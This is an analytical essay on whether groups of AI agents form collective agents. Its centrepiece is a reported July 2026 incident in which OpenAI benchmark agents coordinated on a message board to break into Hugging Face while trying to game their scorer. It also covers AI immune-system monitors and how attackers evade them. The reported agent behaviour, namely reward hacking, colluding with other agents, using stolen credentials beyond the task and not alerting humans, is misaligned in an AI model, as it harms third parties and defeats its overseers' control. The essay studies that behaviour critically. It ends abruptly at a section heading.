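In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect machine intelligence to grow mainly through such groups, rather than through the commonly imagined single mind that improves itself until it far exceeds ours. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts, for example, belonged to a system that could do more than he understood.

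An earlier study by Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others examined DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two AI models that reason step by step before answering. It found that their written reasoning often resembled a debate between people with different views. Experiments that prompted more of this debate showed that it partly explains the models' accuracy on hard problems. Evans and colleagues expect agents to extend the method by copying themselves, giving each copy part of a problem and combining the results.

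The study supports debate as a way of reasoning, but it doesn't show that a model contains a group. A single novelist can write an argument between five characters. The historical claim is also about collective intelligence rather than agency, since a system of grain accounts can inform decisions without having aims.

Once a model is good enough at a task, extra agents are also unlikely to improve the result, according to *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. This threshold correctly predicted the effect of adding agents in 94% of the configurations tested on two sets of computing tasks. The researchers present it as a practical rule, not a universal law, so extra agents may still help with problems too large for any one agent.

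Developers now often train models on people's ratings of their answers. Evans and colleagues liken this to a parent correcting a child and think it cannot scale to billions of agents. To keep agents safe, they propose "institutional alignment", in which agents fill defined roles that check one another, as judges, lawyers and juries do in a court. For example, a government's AI might audit a company's hiring system.

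Checks among agents work only if the agents make different mistakes. Suppose each of 11 judges is right 70% of the time. A majority will be right about 92% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 70% of the time if the judges are copies that always make the same mistakes. An institution staffed by copies of one model might therefore look well balanced while providing almost no check.

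Evans and colleagues cite the major evolutionary transitions as a precedent, but they also call conflict "a resource" and compare the growth of intelligence to the growth of a city. In Queller and Strassmann's terms, they are describing a society rather than an organism. The temporary groups they imagine would also dissolve once they had solved a problem, leaving no descendants for selection to act on.

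### Copies as a group agent

Genewein and colleagues treat group agency as one of four routes from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly matches human abilities, to superintelligence, which would exceed the abilities of large organisations. Drawing on List and Pettit, they suggest that many AGI agents could form a group agent, such as a fully automated corporation, with beliefs and aims distinct from those of its members.

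They think such a group could be much more centralised than a human company. People exchange information slowly, so large organisations need layers of managers. An AI chief executive might be able to talk to every employee directly, especially if the employees were copies of the same agent.

The report leaves open how much a group of similar agents would gain beyond speed. Human groups benefit from working in parallel and from combining different skills. In today's AI groups, specialisation is often superficial because the members are the same general model with different instructions. Anthropic reports that agents searching for software flaws learned to specialise, but that coordination becomes much harder when agents depend on one another's work. If one agent misses a flaw, the others can search unaffected, but a mistake in one part of a large program can break the rest.

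Genewein and colleagues also suggest that group agency might easily emerge once agents specialise and have to cooperate. This seems insufficient, since traders in a market specialise and have to cooperate without forming a group agent. Copying doesn't remove the discursive dilemma either. Three copies of one model that read different evidence could vote exactly as the three judges did in the breach of contract case, and their majority views would be inconsistent.

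A group of copies would have a much stronger claim to agency if it kept a common record of its judgements, checked it for contradictions and acted on the result. Its members would not need to be identical to do this. If one copy made every decision and the others only carried out its orders, it might be more accurate to call the system a single agent with many tools.

### Humans and AI as one individual

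The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey argued in 2023, and again with Michael Hochberg in 2025, that humans and AI might form a single unit through an evolutionary transition in individuality. Because the partners are unrelated, the transition would be egalitarian, like the one that joined mitochondria to their host cells.

Depending on AI would not be enough. For natural selection to act on a human and an AI as one unit, three conditions would have to hold:

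1. The human–AI pairs differ in ways that affect how many descendant pairs they leave.
2. The partners reproduce together, so that a child receives an AI derived from its parents' AI.
3. The new pairs resemble the ones they came from.

An AI that helped its family raise children would then spread along with that family.

People don't currently pass on AI in this way. Millions of unrelated users share the same model, and its developer can replace it for all of them at once. Families that did inherit their own AI systems would also have to keep them for a long time. If a family had a 20% chance of switching to an unrelated system each year, its chance of keeping the original line for a 25-year human generation would be 0.8²⁵, or about 0.4%.

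For now, companies decide which models to copy, and a model can spread by attracting paying customers even if it doesn't help them have or raise children. A society could link human and AI lineages by giving each child an AI derived from its parents' AIs and forbidding replacements. But it would probably have to enforce that rule for many human generations before selection had much effect.

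## The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

In most experiments with copied agents, researchers put the agents together on purpose, but in July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found one another. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of these agents were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of a public model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

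OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tests in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to learn how the automated scorer worked.

### Who investigated

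*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence about how the agents worked together. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which tests what AI systems can do, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between late July and mid-August.

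OpenAI gave the investigators 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. The first 285 or so transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, so OpenAI supplied a much fuller set for the third visit. To check that set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and found the likely author of 99 among the transcripts.

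OpenAI also limited the scope of the investigation. It covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material dated from 7 July or later. It did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though the investigators state that, except where they note it, nothing important to their conclusions was lost. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They could not run experiments on the main model because OpenAI had withdrawn it even from its own researchers.

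The three investigators could not read so much text in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had also supplied about 5% of the participants. These AI readers often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and they made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the readers had lied, and they warn that the readers' choice of anecdotes may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated. The anecdotes about teamwork, on which the case for collective agency depends heavily, are therefore less reliable than the counts of agents and messages.

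### How the group formed

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible posted a request for help on a board that other agents could see. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never took part, probably because they never came across the board.

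Early on 11 July, one agent showed that a way into Hugging Face's systems worked. By that afternoon, roughly 60% of the messages on the board were about the attack. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, the share taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%, though some may have joined only briefly. The share of all agents that took part was lower, at 700 out of 1,200, probably because many of the others had stopped running before the attack or arrived after it.

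### Conventions and coordinators

The agents soon had names for themselves and standard ways to mark questions, answers and results. They used words such as HOLD, VETO, STOP and "owner" to manage shared resources. Some conventions spread by imitation. On 9 July, one agent created a personal mailbox, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and others copied it.

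The agents could use the conventions to settle practical problems. One team had given a single agent the right to change a shared file, but the file disappeared and the agent stopped responding. A teammate looked at how the group had handled an earlier absence, announced a countdown and, when nobody objected, restored the file. The first agent later returned and thanked the teammate.

Agents also used the board to decide what was acceptable. One asked for "CONSENT or VETO" before emailing the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed the email because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed. Yet the agent that vetoed the email had itself found the way into Hugging Face.

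No single agent controlled the board. The most visible coordinator sent about 20% of all assignments on 9 July, about 5% by 11 July, and roughly 10% over the periods when it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often delegated parts of them, so its influence extended beyond its own messages. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. Other agents coordinated most of the attack on Hugging Face.

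Work could also outlast the agent that began it. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and more computing time left, and the newcomer became the most visible coordinator.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some experiments could help everyone on the board but were likely to ruin the task of the agent that tried them. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little computing time left and sometimes pressured them. One recruit wrote "We should obey collective", then tried to delay for two hours. When another agent urged it to honour its promise, it wrote "We'll honor". The investigators did not confirm that it ran the experiment.

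Other agents damaged their own runs. One tried a risky experiment after another agent urged it to, and never reported back. Within ten minutes, agents were warning one another not to repeat the experiment.

These sacrifices are weaker evidence of devotion to the group than they seem. Many of the volunteers were almost out of time or thought they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the answer to their task in a forbidden way. One wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent with little to lose can volunteer without caring much about the others, as in the example of the 101 copies. If the experiment would bring the others two extra successes on average, an agent giving up a 50% chance of success has to value each of those successes more than a quarter as much as its own for the sacrifice to be worthwhile. An agent that thinks it has only a 0.1% chance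 needs almost no concern for the others.

Similarly, honeybee workers usually take up foraging, their most dangerous job, in the last weeks of their lives. Natural selection produced this pattern in bees, whereas among the AI agents, recruiters looked for those with little to lose. An agent with better prospects could behave differently. For example, the agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment prepared one itself, but cancelled it minutes before submitting its work because it judged the danger to its own task too great.

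### Refusals, duplication and conflict

At least one agent recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part. Another had the access to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and declined to on ethical grounds, but it kept using stolen credentials. Such restraint was rare, and many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and then continued. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

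The agents also wasted a lot of effort. The most visible coordinator complained of "too many duplicate efforts", and the two separate inventions of the mailbox are a small example. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Toby Ord of Oxford University estimated how much overlap reduces what agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol achieve. He used an economists' formula in which *N* workers achieve as much as *N*^λ workers would without overlap, and he put λ between 0.5 and 0.7. If the same range applied to this attack, 700 agents would have achieved as much as between 26 and 98 agents working without overlap. This is only a rough guide, because most of the attackers ran on a different model.

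Some agents ignored holds, and others followed the rules in a way that defeated their purpose. One announced that it would act unless somebody vetoed its plan, waited about 40 seconds and went ahead. Another found that somebody had overwritten a shared file despite its HOLD, and wondered whether the culprit was "reckless or malign", in the investigators' paraphrase. After one agent accidentally impersonated another on 13 July, some began signing their messages to prove who had written them. At least 19 agents posted what others needed to check their signatures, but one agent acted on a signed instruction without checking the signature.

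Around 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped running at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack that were still active. The investigators think an outside process probably ended them. Activity then fell sharply, partly because the attack had produced little that helped the agents fool the scorer. Most of the work had stopped by 13 July, when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents. The decline shows how much the group depended on having many agents running at the same time. But we can't tell whether the group could have replaced its coordinators, because so many ordinary agents stopped along with them.

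### Why they cooperated

Shared interests explain much of the agents' cooperation. Many agents had impossible tasks, so a general way to cheat would have helped them all. Each agent also had its own task and score, so one agent's success did not lower another's score. Sharing a discovery required only writing a message.

The agents' written reasons fit this explanation, although these may not reveal what caused their behaviour. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. Of these agents, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping peers or the collective; some gave more than one reason. The investigators did not check the sorting carefully.

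Shared interests do not fully explain why the agents cooperated. Agents often gave away information they no longer needed, and some called this altruistic. The investigators did not notice agents trying to free-ride on the others' work. Many agents seemed generally inclined to help whoever they regarded as a peer.

That inclination most likely came from training. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said in interviews that the company now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and encourages them to reach goals together. Understanding AI reports that he called this "a very difficult thing to train". Earlier models had learned to reason alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning.

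Copies of those earlier models were as similar to each other as the copies that attacked Hugging Face, yet they seemed to prefer working alone. This supports the view that copies cooperate when someone trains them to, and Shulman's argument about superorganisms also depends on that view. However, the comparison is not a controlled experiment. Brown attributed the change mainly to models becoming more general and more powerful, and he was describing OpenAI's models as a whole, not the research model behind the attack.

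An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they accepted assignments from strangers. According to Situational Intelligence's *The inside story on why OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI found in its own technical report that training had inadvertently taught the models to cheat and to communicate. Cooperation between agents is also common elsewhere in the industry. Hugging Face runs a site where people can add their agents to a shared message board, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, was "not so surprised" by the collusion, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026).

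### What the board shared with a colony

The agents used the board for stigmergy, as insects in a colony use the traces they leave for one another. An agent could leave a message, stop running and still influence agents that arrived later. Recruitment also reinforced itself, because each success on 11 July drew in more agents, which produced more successes to report.

Lasting traces can preserve mistakes too. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks, and they could simply have submitted those answers. But they believed the scorer would reject answers obtained in a forbidden way, so they spent days trying to get round a check that OpenAI had not included. They resembled the Argentine ants that kept to a long branch after a shorter one became available.

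The agents did correct some other errors. They dropped one theory about why their workspaces kept restarting after they found enough counterexamples. They could observe restarts, but an agent's run ended when it submitted its work, so it normally could not report how the scorer had treated that work. The agents' ability to correct a belief on the board therefore depended on whether an agent that was still running could test it.

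On 11 July, at least, the agents on the board were closer than most human groups to Queller and Strassmann's organism corner, where cooperation is high and conflict is low. Nearly all of them cooperated, and most of their quarrels were about who should do what and when, not about whose interests should win. But their cooperation was hardly challenged, because nothing in the tests made them rivals. Worker bees, by contrast, keep raising the queen's sons although each would gain from raising her own. Nobody knows whether these agents would have gone on sharing their discoveries if OpenAI had promised to keep only the highest scorers.

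The board was also not a unit of selection. Its agents left no offspring, and which models would run again depended on OpenAI's decision rather than on the attack's success.

### Grinbaum's account of the Board

In an essay about the incident, Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, distinguishes the message board, which was only a place to store messages, from "the Board", the social order that arose through its use. He gives four reasons for treating the Board as an entity:

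1. It emerged without anyone designing it.
2. It persisted while individual agents came and went.
3. It was one group with different roles inside it.
4. It had authority, in the sense that agents treated its demands as reasons to act.

The fourth is the most important. Agents created the conventions by using them, and then had to take them into account as rules. Grinbaum calls this loop "self-transcendence", a term from the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy. His evidence includes the recruit that wrote about obeying the collective, and agents that took their concerns to the board instead of to a human. He uses the word "authority" to describe how the agents behaved, and doesn't claim that they had a duty to obey.

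Grinbaum stops short of calling the Board a corporate agent. Its membership kept changing, it had no unified procedure for making decisions, and nobody could hold it responsible as a body. He compares it to queues and markets, which exist only through individuals' actions but still constrain those individuals.

The title refers to an ancient Jewish text, the *Book of the Watchers*, in which two hundred angels swear an oath on Mount Hermon to carry out a forbidden plan together. The agents' messages contain no such oath. Grinbaum expects people to invent a founding moment anyway, because a story with a beginning and a main character is easier to understand than thousands of small exchanges. The first message on the board could easily become that moment, although its author was only asking for help. He also warns that blaming a "rogue collective" may distract from the responsibility of the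 people who designed and ran the tests.

Grinbaum's account of how conventions gained force is convincing, but the evidence that the group as a whole had authority is weaker. An agent that obeyed a message might have been deferring to the collective, or it might have been following an instruction, as language models learn to do. Wijk and colleagues note that agents may have taken requests from other agents as instructions. In that case, an agent might have obeyed a stranger's message just as readily if the message had never mentioned a group. The phrase "obey collective" supports Grinbaum's reading in one case, but the failed holds show that any authority the group had was limited.

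### Was the board a group agent?

List and Pettit's first condition is that a group has states that represent how things are. The board's messages described the tests in detail, including the mistaken belief about the scorer, and newcomers relied on that description. But readers also rely on claims in a library's books, and the library doesn't believe those claims. The board had no way to mark a claim as the group's view, separate from what its members thought.

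The second condition, that the group has aims, has a similar problem, because the agents could attack the same company without the group adopting a purpose. Most agents wanted a general way to fool the scorer, so their individual aims overlapped. In the sample of 100 attackers, about 60% mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

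The agents did better on the third condition, acting on beliefs and aims. They divided up large projects, learned from failures and achieved things that the investigators think a single agent probably could not have. But they had no general method for settling contradictions. A single veto stopped the email to the dataset's owner, while another agent treated 40 seconds of silence as permission, so whether the group approved a plan could depend on which agents happened to be reading.

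The group shows the same gap on Pettit's further elements. It had the acquiescence of most members, but no authorised voice. A signature could show which agent had written a message, but not that the agent spoke for anyone else. If Hugging Face had tried to negotiate an end to the attack, no agent could have made a promise that bound the others.

The board as a whole was therefore not a group agent between 8 and 13 July. Grinbaum is right about this, although the word "authority" may imply slightly more unity than the evidence supports. Some of the smaller teams had a better claim to being one. The team with the shared file had a plan, a rule about who could change it and a way to replace a missing member. Such a team was an agent in about the same limited sense as a honeybee swarm choosing a nest, because it acted as a unit on one question for a short time.

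The attack is the hardest case, because over 90% of the established members turned to a single target within hours, much as a swarm settles on one site. But unlike a swarm, which has to end up in one place, the agents did not need to agree. Each could join the attack for its own reasons or continue with another project if it preferred.

### Evidence that would decide the matter

This conclusion covers only a few days. The investigators found that a later set of agents rediscovered the board after 13 July and adopted the practice of signing messages. If those agents also continued the earlier group's unfinished projects and treated its commitments as binding, the case for a lasting group agent would be stronger. If they only borrowed useful techniques, they would be more like a new business that moves into an old office. Records that could show which happened exist, but they fall outside the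 dates the investigation covered.

Other questions need experiments, which researchers could run with harmless tasks on properly isolated computers. One experiment could compare models with and without training in teamwork, and then make the agents compete for a limited number of passing scores. If cooperation collapsed under competition, it had depended on shared interests. Another experiment could send agents the same request in two versions, one from a single stranger and one in the name of the group. Grinbaum's account predicts that agents would comply more with the second, especially when complying requires a sacrifice.

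The most direct test of collective agency would be to give different members evidence that leads to contradictory plans. If the group is an agent, some procedure should detect the contradiction, settle it and change what members do, including those who disagreed. That procedure should also keep working after researchers remove the coordinators and leave everyone else running, though the events of 12 July did not test whether it would.

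We could also learn more from the existing transcripts. Nobody has published how often agents refused requests to risk their tasks, or how their answers varied with their chances of success. People, or an AI model from another company, could read a random sample and measure both. If agents that were likely to succeed often accepted, they cared about the group a good deal more than the known examples suggest.

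## How biological images change judgements of AI risk

After the attack on Hugging Face, commentators called the agents a swarm, a hive, a colony and a tribe. The choice of word might affect readers' views of how dangerous such agents are and what companies or governments should do about them. Psychologists have tested for these kinds of effects, mostly with short texts about immigration and crime.

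### The nation as a body that can catch a disease

In *Evidence That Self-Relevant Motives and Metaphoric Framing Interact*, Landau, Sullivan and Greenberg (2009) tested whether people who fear contamination of their own bodies become more hostile to immigration when they think of their country as a body. Language Log's *Framing a poll* describes the experiment. 69 students in Arizona read an article that presented airborne bacteria as either harmful or harmless. They then read an essay about American affairs that did not mention immigration. Some students read a version with bodily language, such as a "growth spurt" after the Civil War, and the rest read a version that made the same points literally. All of them then rated statements about immigration and the minimum wage on a nine-point scale.

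The article on harmful bacteria made students more opposed to immigration only if they had also read the essay with bodily language. Their views on the minimum wage did not change.

In his Language Log post, the linguist Mark Liberman estimated the effect at roughly 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations, which is large. But the article on bacteria raised the students' concern about harmful substances by only about half a standard deviation, and it would be odd for an indirect effect to be larger than the direct effect it depends on. With about 17 students in each of the four groups, the margin of error for a comparison between two groups is about 0.7 standard deviations, so the true effect could be much smaller.

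*Is the Cure a Wall?* reports three studies that described immigration itself as a disease. Under some conditions this made people more hostile to immigrants, especially people who habitually worry about disease. But the metaphor had little effect when there was a literal disease threat, whereas the bodily language in the Arizona experiment had an effect only when there was such a threat. These results don't contradict each other outright, because the metaphors were different, but they make it hard to predict when a bodily image will change anyone's mind.

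### Crime as a beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, first asked 28 people how a city should deal with a real beast or a real virus. Everyone wanted to capture the beast and then kill or cage it, and to find the source of the virus and stop it spreading. The researchers then gave other people a report that described rising crime in the fictional city of Addison as either a beast or a virus. In the first three experiments, readers proposed their own solutions, which the researchers classed as enforcement (such as more police) or social reform (such as better schools). In the last two, readers chose which issue to investigate.

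| Experiment | Responses analysed | Enforcement after "beast" | Enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphor repeated in the report | 455 | 74% | 56% |
| One metaphorical word at the start | 246 | 71% | 54% |
| Readers gave a synonym for the word, then read a report without it | 220 | 64% | 65% |
| Choice of issue, metaphor at the start | 178 | 40% | 22% |
| Choice of issue, metaphor at the end | 172 | 31% | 36% |

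Thinking about the word "beast" beforehand had no effect, so the result does not come from word association alone. The metaphor seemed to matter only when it appeared at the start of the report, which suggests that readers used it to interpret what came next. If so, "swarm" would affect readers more in a headline than in a closing paragraph. In the first experiment, only 3% of participants named the metaphor as the most influential part of the report, and most pointed to the crime statistics. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) found an effect even among people who could not remember which metaphor they had read.

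Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, pointed out that these studies had no neutral version for comparison. They added one that called crime a "problem", and tested reports with and without other phrases, such as "regain its strength", that might have reinforced the metaphor. They ran four experiments, the first with 253 Dutch participants and the others with 259, 252 and 1,026 Americans. Participants ranked five policies, and the researchers counted how many of each person's top two involved enforcement. They found no effect of the metaphor in any experiment. In the largest, the average counts were 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem".

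The first two experiments also measured opinions before people read the report. Readers of every version moved towards enforcement, from an average of 0.75 to 1.15 in the American experiment. Steen and colleagues attributed this to reading about crime. But the earlier question was about the country's top ten cities and the later one about a city where crime was rising fast, so this change may explain part of the shift.

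Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that public understanding of one policy had changed. Both teams had counted neighbourhood watch programmes as enforcement. In an earlier survey, 35 people rated these programmes 59 on average, on a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), but in 2014 a sample of 242 people rated them 37. Thibodeau and Boroditsky combined the relevant data from Steen's largest experiment with data from a new one of their own and counted neighbourhood watch as reform. In this analysis, 34.0% of readers chose enforcement after reading "beast", compared with 29.6% after "virus". When they had counted neighbourhood watch as enforcement, their analysis had found the opposite effect.

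The new classification is reasonable, but a result that reverses when researchers reclassify one of five answers is weak evidence. A further experiment avoided the problem by offering 521 people only two policies, more police patrols or school reform. Patrols were the choice of 61.0% after "beast" and 53.4% after "virus". One measure of the size of such an effect is

*w* = √(χ²/*N*)

where χ² measures how far the answers depart from what we would expect if the metaphor made no difference, and *N* is the number of people. This experiment gives √(4.24/521), or about 0.09, compared with √(13.94/455), or about 0.18, for the first experiment in 2011. By convention, 0.1 is a small effect.

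The 2011 paper claimed that one metaphor could change opinions by more than the difference between Democrats and Republicans. But in the experiment with two policies, 70.7% of Republicans and 48.8% of Democrats chose patrols, a gap nearly three times as large as the metaphor's effect. *Metaphors We Think With*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, records a successful German replication from 2016. A single metaphor probably shifts some judgements a little, but much less than the early results suggested.

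### Metaphors for AI

In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues published a study of the metaphors that Americans use for AI, based on more than 12,000 responses collected over a year. They identified 20 common metaphors, including tools, brains and thieves. By the researchers' measures, the metaphors became 34% more human-like and 41% warmer during that time. People's metaphors, together with how human-like, warm and competent they made AI seem, accounted for about 21% of the variation in trust in AI and 18% of the variation in willingness to use it. But people who already trust AI may choose friendlier metaphors, and the researchers asked about AI in general, not about groups of agents.

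In a 2023 review, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI and argued that they can influence which laws seem relevant. For example, a lawmaker who thinks of AI as a product may turn to product liability, while one who thinks of it as a weapon may turn to arms control. The review doesn't measure how much analogies affect policy.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether calling AI agents a "hive" or "swarm" changes how people judge them. Researchers could give readers the same facts about an incident and vary only whether the text calls the agents a hive, a swarm or a group of programs. They would need about 660 readers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the experiment with two policies.

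For now, claims about how such language affects the public are educated guesses. In *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, the computer scientist Newport thinks a swarm somehow seems scarier than a single entity, although he considers the explanation of the July attack fairly mundane. In Fortune, Ahmed (2026) worries that metaphors such as "going rogue" may add to the problem they are meant to explain.

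### Four images of AI agents

In CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?*, the AI safety researcher David Krueger compared a swarm of agents to a colony of bees, which he said all work for the hive and might be "better viewed as having one single mind". The psychologist Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, argued instead that the agents behaved as a tribe. In Time, the mathematician Giansiracusa (2026), in *AI Colonies Are Coming*, claimed that the most important thing about AI is what a colony of models can accomplish together. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, feared a "digital state of nature", after Hobbes's picture of life without a common power.

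The table sets out what each image suggests, which may differ from what the writer recommends.

| Image | What readers may expect | Who seems responsible | Suggested remedy | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bees with one mind | Agents that sacrifice themselves for one aim | The hive itself, or whoever released it | Contain or destroy the whole group | The agents put a common aim above their own tasks |
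| Tribe | Loyalty, lasting customs and hostility to outsiders | The group's culture and its most influential members | Limit what agents can copy from one another and pass on | Agents learn norms from one another and keep them |
| Productive colony | Groups that can do more than any single model | Whoever assembles the group | Test groups as well as single models | Working together adds abilities that the members lack |
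| State of nature | Rivalry in which restraint is costly | Whoever should have set the rules | Enforceable rules | The agents' interests conflict, and restraint puts them at a disadvantage |

Krueger's image only partly fits the July agents, because many of those that risked their own tasks had little to lose. Even bees aren't quite as united as he suggests, since workers destroy eggs laid by other workers.

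Krueger also compared the agents to prisoners whose handcuffs someone has removed for a test. This comparison leads to different conclusions, because prisoners have separate wills and the people who removed the handcuffs are clearly responsible. *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026), a Fortune commentary written before the attack, called for a global shutdown of advanced AI development, enforced by controlling the chips it needs. The case for a shutdown depends on whether developers can control their systems, and we can't learn that by comparing the agents to bees or prisoners.

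Morris distinguishes swarms, whose members respond to their neighbours, from tribes, whose members share common knowledge. He thinks humans first learned to imitate their peers, then to emulate those with prestige, and finally to preserve the ways of the past. He finds all three stages in the agents' commands, sacrifices and signatures. He also regards tribalism as a basis for cooperation, so he does not use the word simply as an insult (Brown Alumni Magazine, 2025).

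His image fits how conventions spread on the board better than the bee colony does. But he infers too much when he says these behaviours emerged in the same steps as in human evolution. The agents had learned from vast amounts of human writing, which is full of vetoes, signatures and appeals to sacrifice, so they did not have to invent such customs. They also showed no sign of the hostility between groups that people associate with tribes.

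His distinction suggests a test. Morris says a few compromised agents can mislead a whole swarm because its members follow their neighbours. A group with effective norms for checking who is speaking should resist such impostors better. Researchers could add impostors to groups with and without signed messages and measure how many agents follow them. The July agents didn't always check signatures, so a group can have a custom of signing messages without being protected by it.

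Giansiracusa's claim about colonies concerns collective intelligence, which doesn't require a common will. The evidence for the claim is mixed. In SwarmWorld, agents that shared a world outperformed isolated agents at maintaining many devices, but adding agents often stops helping once a single model is good enough at a task.

Bariach and Law give the example of a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten return with a catch. The captains who turned back have lost a day's income, and some may ignore the next warning. Bariach and Law conclude that training each agent to behave well is not enough, and that people also need to shape the incentives agents face when they interact. For example, suppose a catch is worth £1,000 and a boat that ignores the warning has a 5% chance of being caught. A fine above £20,000 would make turning back more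 profitable on average, even for a captain who doesn't care about whales.

This argument fits markets where agents from rival companies compete, and it resembles the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* that organisations fall behind competitors if they refuse to replace people. It does not fit the Hugging Face attack well, because those agents had no conflicting interests and were dangerous partly because they cooperated well. Better enforcement of promises between them might have made the attack more effective. Hobbes's remedy also leaves open who should hold the common power over agents owned by companies in different countries.

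### Computer immune systems

The American computer scientist Stephanie Forrest turned the immune system analogy into a working method for detecting abnormal data. The body makes immune cells called T cells with randomly varied receptors and destroys most of those that react strongly to its own tissue. In 1994, Forrest and colleagues proposed doing the same with random patterns called detectors. A computer compares each detector with a record of its normal data, or "self", and discards any that match. The remaining detectors should match only data outside that record.

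Suppose any detector has a 1% chance of matching a given piece of foreign data. If the detectors' errors are independent, the chance that *n* detectors all miss it is

(1 − 0.01)^*n*

If each detector has a 1% chance of matching any given pattern, a computer with 300 detectors misses an intrusion about 5% of the time. If the record of normal data contains 200 patterns, a random candidate has a 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, chance of matching none of them, so the computer needs about 2,200 candidates to obtain 300 detectors. Three computers with independently chosen detectors would all miss the same intrusion only about 0.01% of the time, compared with 5% if their detectors were identical.

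In 1996, Forrest and colleagues applied the idea of a computer's "self" to running programs. They recorded the short sequences of requests that programs normally made to the operating system, and found that several known attacks produced unusual sequences. But in 2002, David Wagner and Paolo Soto showed how an attacker who learns which sequences are normal can disguise an attack as one that a detector using this method would accept.

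A company could test this defence on AI agents by recording how they normally use their tools, staging harmless attacks, and counting the attacks the monitor detects and its false alarms. But someone has to decide what counts as normal. OpenAI had asked its agents to break into software, so a monitor trained on those tests might have classified break-ins as normal. Checking which model an agent ran on would not have helped either, because the attackers ran on the same models as agents that never took part.

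The image of an immune system can also hide a disagreement about what the "self" is. To Hugging Face, every agent using stolen credentials was an intruder, while to OpenAI the same agents were part of its own system. The agents on the message board drew a third boundary and used signatures to keep out impostors, so a better immune system for the board would have protected the attack.

### Cancer and contagion

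Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, describes cancer as cells leaving a collective. Healthy cells exchange electrical and chemical signals, which help them build and maintain organs. In Levin's view, a cell cut off from these signals starts to behave like a single-celled organism and treats the rest of the body as its surroundings.

In 2013 Brook Chernet and Levin gave frog embryos genes that promote cancer, then added ion channels that kept the cells' voltage closer to normal. Fewer embryos developed tumour-like growths, although the cancer genes were still active. The result is evidence that electrical signals affect tumours, but it doesn't show that a cell has a self that can shrink. Levin's account is compatible with the standard view that mutations drive cancer, since mutations can disrupt the signals.

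His account suggests that doctors might sometimes reconnect cancer cells with the body instead of killing them. For AI agents, the same advice could help or harm, depending on whom we connect them to. More connections among the July agents would have made matters worse, but a stronger connection to people might have helped. Researchers could give some agents a quick way to report an impossible task, reward correct reports, and measure whether those agents cheat less than others. The experiment would be useful, but it assumes that agents should answer to the people running it. Cells normally serve the body because their genes reach the next generation by the same route, but biology doesn't determine whom an AI agent should serve.

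Thibodeau and Boroditsky note that comparing crime to illness can mean likening it to a cancer growing inside society or to an infection that passes from person to person. The second image is more useful here because we can study how behaviour spreads without deciding what the self is. If each agent that joins an attack draws in two others on average, blocking more than half of that recruitment brings the average below one, and recruitment eventually dies out. The comparison is limited because people don't usually seek out infections, whereas agents went to the board expecting it to help them.

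### Two opposite errors

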